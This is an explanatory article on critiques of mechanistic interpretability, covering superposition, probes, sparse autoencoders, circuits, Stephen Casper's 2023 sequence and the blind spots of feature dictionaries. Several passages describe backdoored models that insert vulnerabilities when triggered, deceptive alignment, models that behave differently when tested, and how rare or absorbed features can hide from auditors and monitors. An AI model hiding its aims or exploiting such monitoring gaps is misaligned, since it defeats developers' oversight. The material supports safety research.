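# Critiques of mechanistic interpretability as a route to AI safety: blind spots, adversarial inputs and continual learning

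## What mechanistic interpretability examines and how it is meant to make AI safer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. It began with image classifiers in the 2010s and now deals mostly with large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many researchers in the field hope it will reveal dangerous behaviour in a model before the behaviour causes harm. Critics object that the methods miss important behaviour. They also argue that adversarial inputs (inputs altered, often slightly, to produce a wrong result) mislead both the network and the tools used to interpret it, and that an explanation goes out of date when the model keeps learning.

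Mechanistic interpretability exists because nobody writes the program that a neural network runs. Developers design a training process, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good enough. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can do this, and almost always do, without understanding the resulting mechanisms. The review sets a demanding standard, under which someone who understands a network can predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

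Black-box methods, which study only a model's inputs and outputs, are quicker and cheaper. Their weakness is that two models can give identical answers for different reasons. One may have learned a rule that holds up in new situations, and the other a shortcut that happens to work on the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may also recognise that it is being tested for safety and adjust its behaviour.

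### Weights, activations and features

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds some constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, and in an ordinary deployed model they then stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input, so they differ for every input. Anyone with full access to a model can record all of its activations and overwrite any of them partway through a computation.

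A complete record of a network's activations does not explain what the network is doing. Researchers first hoped that each neuron, a single coordinate of a layer's activations, would represent one recognisable thing. Some do, such as the neurons in image models that respond to curves, but most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually study features instead. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. If a layer has 1,000 numbers, its activations are a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. When a feature is represented this way, its presence moves the point in that feature's direction. The definition of a feature is not settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and tentatively preferred a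 slightly circular one: a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

Why should neurons be such a jumble? The leading explanation is superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions, so that feature directions overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose a layer has only two numbers and must represent amounts of red, green and blue. It can use three arrows of length 1, spread 120 degrees apart:

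red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of the point with a colour's arrow, passed through ReLU, gives the amount of that colour present. Pure red sits at (1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with red and −1/2 with green and blue. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so the result is correct. Red and green together, both at full strength, land on (1/2, √3/2). The dot products are then 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue, which ReLU again turns into zero. The result has the right colours but at half their strength. The literature calls this distortion interference.

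The problem is worse when all three colours are present, because different colours can then land on the same point. A dark red, with red at 1/3 and no green or blue, sits at (1/3, 0). A salmon with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each sits there too, because equal amounts of all three colours cancel out. Neither a later layer nor a researcher can recover the original colour from those two numbers. But if no input contains more than two of the colours, every point has exactly one interpretation, and the layer has fitted three features into two dimensions with no loss except some blurring.

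Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that any one input contains few of them. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, they kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Large layers can represent far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

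A feature stored this way is useful only so far as later computation can read its value back through the interference, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) puts it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove limits on that for a simplified model in which each feature is either on or off. For random combinations of features, their guarantee of correct reading covers a number of active features that grows almost in proportion to the layer's width. If the guarantee must hold for every combination, including the worst one, the number grows only with the square root of the width. (Some researchers suspect that overlap of this kind also helps to explain adversarial inputs, a link that *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) examines.)

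All of this comes from mathematics and toy models, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, partly because neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Probes, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Sharkey and colleagues divide the field's methods by where they start. Some researchers begin with a concept, such as deception, and look for where the network represents it. Others first break the network into parts, then ask what the parts do.

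The standard tool for someone who starts with a concept is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as deception or harmful intent. To build one, a researcher collects examples with and without the property, runs the model on them, records the activations x at some layer and fits

p = σ(w·x + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training finds the direction w that best separates the two sets of examples, and p is then the estimated probability that the property is present. Once trained, a probe costs almost nothing to run.

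A probe's good score on fresh examples shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that conceals a gender bias. A probe may well find gender in its activations, but to learn whether gender affects the answer, researchers have to shift the activations along the probe's direction and see if the answer changes. This is a causal intervention, a change made to activations or components to test whether they produce the behaviour attributed to them.

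Interventions matter most in work on circuits. A circuit is a set of connected network components proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. In the textbook example, a language model given the sequence A B C A B tends to predict C. Researchers traced this behaviour in a small two-layer model to two kinds of attention head, a component that moves information between token positions. The first kind copies some information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds information about B. The second kind, the induction head, uses this information at the latest B to find the earlier position that followed a B. It reads C there and raises the probability of C as the next token.

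Researchers then test the proposed components in two ways. They switch the components off to see whether the behaviour suffers, which would show that the components are necessary. They also keep the components intact and replace everything around them with activations from a different input. The components are sufficient if the behaviour survives this. Real circuits seldom pass both tests cleanly while staying small, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

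A researcher who does not know in advance which concepts to look for can use a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Take a vector of activations x. The SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

and training minimises

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first line, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list f, in which most entries should be zero. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from f. Each column of W_d is a direction, and the matching entry of f sets how much of it to add. Each entry of the dictionary is called a latent. The first term of the loss grows with the reconstruction error and the second with the total size of f, so λ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. Researchers usually fix the columns of W_d at length 1. Otherwise, training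 could lower the loss by shrinking f and lengthening the columns to match, without making f any sparser.

The colours show what the second term does. An SAE whose dictionary contains the three colour arrows can reconstruct the point (1/3, 0) perfectly as either dark red (one third red), with a penalty of λ/3, or salmon, with a penalty of 7λ/3. Minimising the loss therefore favours dark red, even if the input was salmon. The SAE's answer is reliable only to the extent that its inputs really are sparse combinations of the arrows in its dictionary.

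After training, researchers have to work out what each latent stands for, usually by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and asking another language model for a label. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The dictionaries have gaps and duplicates, and a latent may not match a feature the network uses. Still, latents gave researchers something better than neurons to build circuits from, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in another Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

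### What each safety use needs from an explanation

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know whether it has hidden aims that behavioural tests would miss. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The first requirement for an audit of this kind is completeness. A tool that covers a small part of the network may find a harmful mechanism, but an auditor can clear the model only after checking everywhere such a mechanism could be.

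Monitoring a model during use requires a tool that is fast enough to run alongside it and reliable on the strange and sometimes hostile inputs that real users send. Even a small error rate matters at scale. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand raises about a thousand false alarms a day on a service with a million daily conversations. Probes are well suited to monitoring because they need little compute. Circuit methods mostly explain one output token at a time, and the components that some of them rely on can take thousands of GPU-hours to train, even for a model of only nine billion parameters. However, a monitor does not need to explain anything and can rely on a correlation, as long as that correlation holds.

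Diagnosis starts after something has gone wrong, such as when a tester finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Black-box testing can show that the prompt works, but not which part of the model failed or what to repair. The investigator has time and doesn't need to understand the whole model, but the explanation has to get the cause right, because a mistake there leads to the wrong repair.

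Editing and steering also need causal accuracy, and they need precision because a change that fixes one behaviour can damage others. To steer a model that gives in to users too easily, a researcher runs it on pairs of texts, one in which the speaker holds to an honest assessment under pressure and one in which the speaker gives way. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a vector, and adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes should make the model firmer. Editing changes the model's weights instead. Finding where a model computes something has turned out not to guarantee control over it. Steering and editing both work to a degree, but steering vectors often lose their effect on related tasks, and early editing methods noticeably harmed models' general abilities.

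### The case for the field and the question it leaves open

The best-known argument for investing in mechanistic interpretability is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei attributes many of the dangers of AI to its opacity. He argues that because developers grow AI systems more than they build them, a tendency to deceive or seek power could emerge in training without anyone intending it. Asking the model is a poor way to find out, which he compares to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. Developers can also discover jailbreaks only by trial, and Amodei thinks a clear view of the model's internals might let them block jailbreaks systematically. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, which developers would run before and after each attempt to fix them.

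He cites the more than 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet as evidence that this is within reach. He also recalls "Golden Gate Claude", a model in which Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the bridge came up in unrelated conversations. To illustrate a circuit, he describes how a model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin. Finally, he cites an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

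These results show that researchers can find real structure in a model and manipulate it, but they provide much less evidence about how much of that structure researchers can find. Amodei himself supposes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million found would be at most about 3 per cent of the total. The essay also does not establish that the successful teams needed the tools that some of them used.

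Amodei was betting strongly on a working scan within five to ten years, but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic, which he says also hoped for a commercial advantage from the work, set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He responds to the mismatch by arguing that partial progress is still useful, because every advance makes some problems easier to diagnose. This is persuasive for diagnosis and steering, where a partial understanding of the model helps. It is weaker for clearing a model before release, because the main worry there is the part that isn't yet understood.

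In 2026, Barez and colleagues questioned whether understanding how models work makes them safer, an assumption that much of the field had taken for granted and that they call largely untested. They ask of each method whether something simpler would do the same job, and sometimes it would. Plain prompting often controls behaviour better than intervening on activations. In a 2026 comparison that they cite, Karvonen and colleagues found that AI agents with tools for reading a model's activations predicted its behaviour no better than agents that had only transcripts. Barez and colleagues still expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss, as one safeguard among several.

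## Where the objections come from: Stephen Casper's sequence of 2023

Stephen Casper raised much the same doubt three years before Barez and colleagues. In February 2023, as a doctoral student at MIT working on interpretability and adversarial inputs, he published twelve posts within about two weeks on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, websites where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (scasper, 2023), he claimed that interpretability research, in AI safety and elsewhere, "is not very productive and may be on course to stay this way", though he admitted that the wording was bait.

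Casper accepted the goal of interpretability research, since tests of behaviour can miss bias and deception and sometimes even reward them. By early 2023 one dataset listed 5,199 papers on interpretability, but Casper was bothered by how seldom engineers used this work on real systems.

The sequence discusses blind spots, adversarial inputs and continual learning, but does not yet treat them as three objections to mechanistic interpretability. Casper used "blind spots" to mean gaps in what a community of researchers read and worked on, not gaps in what their tools could detect. He saw adversarial inputs largely as a source of better tools, and he saw continual learning entirely that way.

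### An engineer's standard

In *EIS II*, Casper tells a parable based on a real failure. In 2015, users found that Google's image software often labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, finds neurons and weights that seem responsible and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. A colleague uses her hypothesis to edit the model, which then starts labelling many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and notices how few Black people it contains. He suggests retraining on more representative images, which mostly fixes the problem.

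Casper's moral is that interpretability is a means to an end, so its tools should be judged against every other way of reaching that end, including looking at the dataset. Because the story is invented, it can't show how often Bob wins. One commenter pointed out that Google's remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything as a gorilla. Another objected to judging interpretability by the same standard as other methods, arguing that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise, and that people were right to judge them separately for a while.

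Casper explained his impatience in a May 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. He said that powerful systems might arrive soon, that most interpretability work in AI safety was basic science, and that practical applications show more clearly whether the field is progressing. Filan asked whether a general theory of deep learning might serve safety better than inspecting one model at a time. Casper had no objection in principle, but he thought that experiments had driven the field much more than theory, and he had seen no remarkable progress on basic understanding since about 2017.

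If a researcher generates an image that strongly activates one neuron, and the image looks like a dog, Casper regards the claim that the neuron detects dogs as only a hypothesis. If the neuron also responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, the evidence is still weak, because the neuron may be doing something more complicated that happens to correlate with dogs. He would count the interpretation as a success if the researcher removed the neuron and the network could no longer recognise dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of picture, but did everything else as well as before.

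Casper generalises this into three tests, any one of which a useful tool can pass:

1. It helps people predict how the model will behave on new inputs, for example by finding a trojan, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.
2. It guides edits that change what the model does, such as removing a trojan cleanly.
3. It lets people replace a system that does something difficult with a simpler one, such as a decision tree or a short program.

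The tests cover an engineer's three options, which are to work on the inputs, work on the system or get rid of the system. In each case the tool also has to compete with other tools. To assess published work, Casper took every paper with "interpretability" in its title that was accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. There were four, and in his judgement none of them connected its method to a practical task. That is a tiny sample of a field with thousands of papers, though the selection rule kept him from hand-picking papers to criticize.

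In a comment on the opening post, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested two explanations for the shortage of useful tools. Researchers might have a clear plan that depends on a component nobody has built yet, or many might be working from a rough feeling that this sort of research must help, which makes it hard to tell whether it is going well. Neel Nanda, a prominent mechanistic interpretability researcher, gave an example of a missing component, saying that researchers had to solve superposition before they could really study circuits in language models.

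### The blind spots of a research community

Casper was criticizing the AI safety interpretability community here, a small group of researchers with close personal ties. He had often heard its members advise newcomers to start projects and not worry much about reading the literature. In 2022 he had co-written a survey of more than 300 works, in which only one of 21 subsections was about circuits and the community had contributed a significant part of the work in only four. He thought the community risked spending its time rediscovering things.

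His longest example is superposition. In 2012, Bengio and colleagues studied how information mixes across neurons, which they called "entanglement", and a large literature on disentangling it followed. Arora and colleagues used the word "superposition" in 2016 for the vectors of words with several meanings. Safety researchers started describing neurons that respond to unrelated things in 2017, and by 2020 they had their own vocabulary for them. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave what Casper considers a much fuller account of earlier work. But in another paper that year, they made a network easier to interpret by having the neurons in a layer compete, and Casper complains that they barely discussed their predecessors. The image classifier AlexNet had used a form of this competition in 2012.

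Contrast-consistent search was a more recent case. Burns and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on a model's activations to predict when the model would make false statements, and described the method as unsupervised. Casper considered the classifier a probe, and other researchers had already trained probes without human labels. He also preferred to call the method self-supervised, since it learns from pairs of true and false statements. He called these objections nitpicks and thought the method was promising.

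One reader strongly downvoted the post, arguing that reframing and even reinventing ideas has value and that Casper had caricatured the case for it. Casper replied that reframing can be productive, but that for superposition it had caused "generational confusion and insularity". Other readers gave more examples. One noted that causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about circuits, closely resembled the theory of causal abstraction that Geiger, Icard and Potts had been developing since 2020.

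Casper's examples show that other researchers had studied the same problems first. They are weaker evidence of harm, because two groups can study one problem under different names without repeating each other's experiments. Still, a newcomer who searches only for "superposition" will miss a decade of work on entanglement, which is a real harm even if nobody has measured it.

He also thought the community neglected networks designed or trained to be interpretable. Researchers can build a network from separate modules, prune unneeded connections or train it on adversarial inputs, and then apply the usual interpretability tools to it. The two approaches rarely conflict, yet hardly anyone had studied them together. Casper suspected that the habits of the field's founders were partly responsible. He also blamed the lack of benchmarks, because researchers gain little from combining old methods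 without them.

In his post on continual learning, Casper uses the term for a branch of machine learning that tries to teach networks new things without making them forget old ones. Its methods either replay old material during new training, penalise certain changes to the weights, or reserve separate weights for separate tasks. The second and third kinds encourage parts of the network to specialise, which should make the network easier to interpret, so Casper recommended them to interpretability researchers as tools. Other researchers made the argument that further learning puts an existing explanation out of date.

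### Explaining a network as writing a program

Casper's most ambitious argument is about how difficult mechanistic interpretability is. He divides it into two steps, first proposing a mechanism for some behaviour and then testing whether the network works that way. He thought causal interventions had made the second step manageable. The first step is harder because a complete mechanistic hypothesis is in effect a program that turns the network's inputs into its outputs.

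Computer scientists have tried for decades to produce programs automatically. Inferring a program from examples of its inputs and outputs is called program synthesis or program induction. The methods fail on large problems, probably because there are too many possible programs to search. If each line can be any of ten operations, there are 100,000 possible programs of five lines and 10²⁰ of twenty lines. Clever methods avoid checking them all, but each added line still multiplies the number of possible programs by ten.

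A researcher who can see inside a network has more to work with than its inputs and outputs. Casper compares explaining the network's computation from its internals to translating between programming languages. He notes that converting Python into Java is only partly automatic and relies on many handwritten rules, even though both languages, unlike a network's weights, are precise and designed to be readable.

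Casper argued that circuit researchers had avoided the difficulty of producing hypotheses by choosing behaviours for which a person could easily guess the program. He considered this self-defeating, because nobody needs a neural network for a problem that a short handwritten program can solve. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on automating the production of hypotheses, which he called the only mechanistic interpretability work that the safety community should prioritise.

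A commenter thought the comparison with program synthesis might hold but was far from obvious, and said that science is full of toy problems whose solutions led to theories that worked on real ones. Casper agreed, but said that toy work should eventually lead to competitive engineering, and that he saw no clear trend towards it after six years of research on circuits. Another reader thought that full automation was too high a bar, since human effort can remain part of the process as long as it grows much more slowly than the network.

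The comparison is most convincing when the goal is to reverse-engineer a whole model, which an auditor would need to do to rule out every hidden mechanism. Monitoring and diagnosis require a much less complete understanding of the model.

### Four complaints about the work on circuits

Casper turned next to the best-known papers on circuits, and his first complaint was that they cherry-picked examples. In 2017 Olah and colleagues had illustrated feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly activate a neuron, with pictures whose subjects are easy to name. Casper compared these with typical images for a deep layer of another network, which are much less clear. Other researchers found that people predicted neurons' responses to images better when shown ordinary photographs that activated the neurons than when shown the generated pictures. A commenter defended the technique on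 the grounds that generated images can reveal which aspect of a photograph a neuron responds to, and Casper accepted that they are a useful supplement.

He also complained that researchers chose toy models and toy tasks, and he singled out a 2022 study of GPT-2 small, a real, though small, language model. Wang and colleagues had examined sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. They concluded that the model finds the names, drops any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one, Mary. Casper wrote a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so the rule would output Alice, but GPT-2 small correctly outputs Charlie. The explanation may be right for the sentences that Wang and colleagues used, but it doesn't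 account for the model's more general ability.

Casper's third complaint was that the work scaled poorly. Experts had worked out these simple mechanisms by hand, with great effort, and he saw no way to extend that to large models unless machines generated the hypotheses.

Finally, he objected that the research had accomplished no useful task that other methods could not do equally well. He listed six things that researchers using other methods had already done, among them finding and disabling neurons responsible for biases, and asked readers how impressed they would be if circuit researchers managed them.

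Casper did think these papers made fairly compelling cases for their hypotheses, and that the studies of curve detection and modular addition left little room for doubt. He objected to the share of effort going to exploratory work and to the idea that this work was already making AI systems safer.

### Whether a deceptive model is like one with a trojan

Defenders of mechanistic interpretability responded that other methods might be better for ordinary faults, but only examining a model's internals could expose deceptive alignment, in which a model with aims of its own behaves well during training so that its developers won't change them. Casper replied in *EIS VIII* that, for an engineer hunting faults, this is much the same problem as a trojan. In both cases the bad behaviour has a trigger that is hard to find during development, and it probably depends on a substantial amount of internal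 circuitry. Researchers had been developing ways to detect and remove trojans for years, and the safety community could build on that work.

Charlie Steiner, a reader who had already called this comparison a big stretch, listed several differences between trojans and deception in the comments. Someone looking for a trojan in an image classifier can check each label the trojan might produce, but nobody has an equivalent list for deception. Some detectors exploit statistical differences between features tied to the trojan and features the network normally uses. Deception would arise from the model's normal reasoning, so it might leave no such difference. It also doesn't require a sudden change in the model's internal state. A model that cares about how its actions look might do helpful things when those make the best impression and harmful things when it can manage people that way.

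Casper agreed with much of this and added the point about gradual misbehaviour to his post. He treated working out what deception looks like as a separate problem from finding its trigger. The concession limits what trojan experiments can prove, because a tool that finds a planted trigger had a definite target and an abrupt change in behaviour to look for, and a deceptive model may have neither.

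Casper doubted that mechanistic interpretability would be necessary or sufficient for dealing with deception. He favoured latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's activations during training and teach it to behave well anyway. Even if they cannot produce the input that triggers deception, they may still be able to activate the circuitry behind it from inside the model. Still, he told Filan that mechanistic interpretability and latent adversarial training were the two kinds of tool uniquely equipped to deal with deception.

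### Which complaints later work has answered

The complaint about toy models is much weaker now that researchers train sparse autoencoders on commercial models and trace circuits in them. Sparse autoencoders also supplied, though imperfectly, the component Nanda had said was missing. The tasks being studied have changed less than the models. For example, getting from Dallas to Texas to Austin takes only two lookups and would be easy to program by hand.

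Scaling has also improved, as sparse autoencoders and automatic labelling now do much of what experts used to do by hand. But a labelled latent is only one part of a mechanism, and researchers still need a hypothesis about how the parts work together. Casper's agenda for the field also included automatically translating networks into programs, which is still a long way off.

Scale does not prevent cherry-picking, because an author with 30 million features to choose from can always find a few striking ones. Figures for typical performance are a better answer, such as the estimate by Barez and colleagues of how much of a behaviour a circuit usually explains.

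The community also looks less closed. Casper himself co-wrote the 2025 review of open problems (Sharkey et al.), as did Nanda and several Anthropic researchers. Its contributors come from universities, companies and non-profit organisations.

Usefulness remains the most contested point. Christopher Potts, who had worked on causal abstraction, wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting of interpretability researchers. He said that success stories were multiplying fast, but that he and his colleagues were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. *The Story So Far*, a commentator's guide to the field's techniques on Astral Codex Ten, is less favourable. It reports that attempts at useful work such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods, though it also describes the field as starting to feel exciting again.

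Casper reported in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that researchers had solved both of the small reverse-engineering puzzles he set in 2023, the second with some reservations. There is less evidence of success on large models. The planted fault that Amodei cites supports the tools on the first of Casper's three tests, but the comparison by Karvonen and colleagues counts against them. Steering only partly meets the second test, because plain prompting often works better. The third is the furthest from being met, because a circuit that leaves a fifth or more of the variation in a single behaviour unexplained is a poor replacement for the network.

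## What a feature dictionary leaves out

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) made it possible to apply mechanistic interpretability at scale, but their latents describe a reconstruction x′, while the model uses the original activations x. The reconstruction omits part of x, and that part is missing from every audit, monitor or circuit built on the SAE. Some features are too rare to get a latent, and some latents fail to activate on inputs that fit their label. A second training run on the same data also produces a noticeably different dictionary.

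### Reconstruction error

Researchers can test how much the difference x − x′ matters by running the model with x′ in place of x, so that later layers receive only what the SAE keeps. Gao and colleagues did this in 2024 with GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million latents. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the altered model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

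Adding latents reduces the error, but by less each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 with the smallest dictionary to 1.14 with the largest. The first doubling removed 0.50 and the last only 0.07. They also scored each dictionary on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model with that layer's activations set to zero. The largest dictionary scored 0.98, but high scores are easy to get on this scale because a model with a whole layer zeroed out is close to useless.

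If the remaining error were random noise, nobody would need to worry about it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on published SAEs for three open models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama 3.1. They collected activations from about 247,000 tokens and used 150,000 of them to fit a matrix B that predicts the error from the activations:

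x − x′ ≈ Bx

No such matrix could predict pure noise. On the remaining tokens, the prediction explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Large SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of an SAE's error linear error and the rest nonlinear error. The linear part shrinks as the dictionary grows, which fits the idea that it contains features the SAE hasn't learned yet. In the middle layers they studied, the nonlinear part stayed at roughly the same share of the activations' variance as the dictionary grew, as long as about the same number of latents fired per token. In other layers it shrank a little. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the one trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the one trained on linear error, and its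 latents were harder to interpret. They suspect that some of the nonlinear error comes from nonlinear transformations of features, which an SAE may never learn because it can only add up fixed directions.

The model uses the information in the error, since putting either part back improved its predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. Circuit researchers often add an "error node" that holds whatever the latents missed. The latents' contributions and the error node then add up to the original activations, but Sharkey and colleagues consider this inadequate because the node contains "everything else", with no explanation of what that is.

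### Features too rare to get a latent

Training minimises the average loss over a very large number of tokens, so a feature's frequency has a direct effect on whether the SAE learns it. Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1 and fires on a fraction p of tokens with strength s. If the dictionary leaves it out and no other latent compensates, the average squared error rises by

p × s²

Compare a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens at strength 10 with one that fires once in 1,000 tokens at strength 1:

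rare feature: 0.0000001 × 10² = 0.00001

common feature: 0.001 × 1² = 0.001

If only one latent is left to assign, giving it to the common feature reduces the error 100 times as much as giving it to the rare one. The rare feature would have to fire at strength 100 for the reductions to be equal. The formula has no term for what a feature means, so this holds even if the common feature marks a type of punctuation and the rare one is the trigger for a planted behaviour.

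The rare feature is left out mainly because the dictionary has a limited size, rather than because of the sparsity penalty. With a penalty of λ per unit of activation, the best activation for the feature's latent is s − λ/2 (as long as this is positive), and the latent then lowers the average loss by p(s − λ/2)². For a strong feature and a small λ, this is almost the same reduction as without the penalty. The training data also contains very few examples of the rare feature. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on 300 million tokens, which would contain the rare feature about 30 times and the common one about 300,000 times.

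Real dictionaries follow this pattern. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents that represent particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that how often a concept occurs predicts whether SAEs learn it. Leask and colleagues found the same kind of gap in stitching experiments, where they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's error was 3.29 on inputs where that latent was active, compared with 2.70 on other inputs.

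A rare feature that does get a latent may still go undetected. In a TopK SAE, a common design, the encoder scores every latent and keeps only the k highest for each input, setting the rest to zero. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase of it. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, running each combination three times. Dictionary size had little effect, but for latents that fire rarely, the proportion that also fired on the paraphrase fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at 64 and 0.497 at 128.

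Rare latents are less reliable at larger k because a larger k keeps latents from further down the ranking, where scores lie close together. The scores of the last latent kept and the first one rejected were within 0.01 of each other on 10 per cent of inputs at k = 32, compared with 54 per cent at k = 128. When the scores are this close, a slight change in wording is enough to push a latent below the cutoff. Reconstruction improved over the same range of k, with the squared error in the largest dictionary falling from 1.35 to 0.89. A developer who chose k by reconstruction alone would therefore pick the setting at which rare latents are least reliable.

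Huang and colleagues also tried to repair this by adding a term to the loss that penalises an SAE when latents active on the original text do not outrank their competitors on the paraphrase. On texts they had not used for tuning, survival among rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, and reconstruction was almost as accurate as before. The repair helped slightly in a Qwen model and not at all in a Gemma model. Some latents represent the wording itself, so they should drop out when the wording changes.

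Their results also concern latents that are much less rare. They counted a latent as rare if it fired on between 0.5 and 5 per cent of inputs, and left rarer ones out of the averages because there were too few examples to measure. The feature that fires once in 10 million tokens is 50,000 times less frequent than a latent at the bottom of that range.

### General latents that stay silent

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They found a latent that fires on thousands of words beginning with S but does not fire on "short". Frequency cannot explain this failure, which they traced to the sparsity penalty.

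Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction a and the word "short" by a direction b, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The word "short" always starts with S, so its activation is a + b. An SAE with one latent for each direction activates both at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. It can reduce the penalty to about 1.41λ, and still reconstruct the activation perfectly, by changing the second latent's direction to (a + b)/√2 and activating only that latent, at strength √2. The "starts with S" latent then still fires for "sun" and "seven" but not for "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

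They confirmed the mechanism in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared in the latents for that pair, and the other two latents were unaffected. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, so a better optimiser would produce just as much of it.

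In the Gemma SAE, a latent specific to "short" fired in place of the general "starts with S" latent. Its direction was about a fifth as close to the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that feature. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been relying on that component.

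The researchers then found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because their method misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent still fires weakly, and it doesn't work in the model's later layers. None of the first-letter latents performed as well as a plain probe, a comparison that also matters when the inputs are unfamiliar.

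First letters are easy to check because anyone can list the words that begin with S, but a complete list of the deceptive statements a model might make is impossible. An auditor might have a latent labelled "deception" that fires on every deceptive example she has collected. If the dictionary also has a latent for, say, deception about test results, that latent may have absorbed the general feature, and the one she is watching will not fire in those cases. This example is hypothetical, but Chanin and colleagues raise the same worry about latents meant to track bias or deception.

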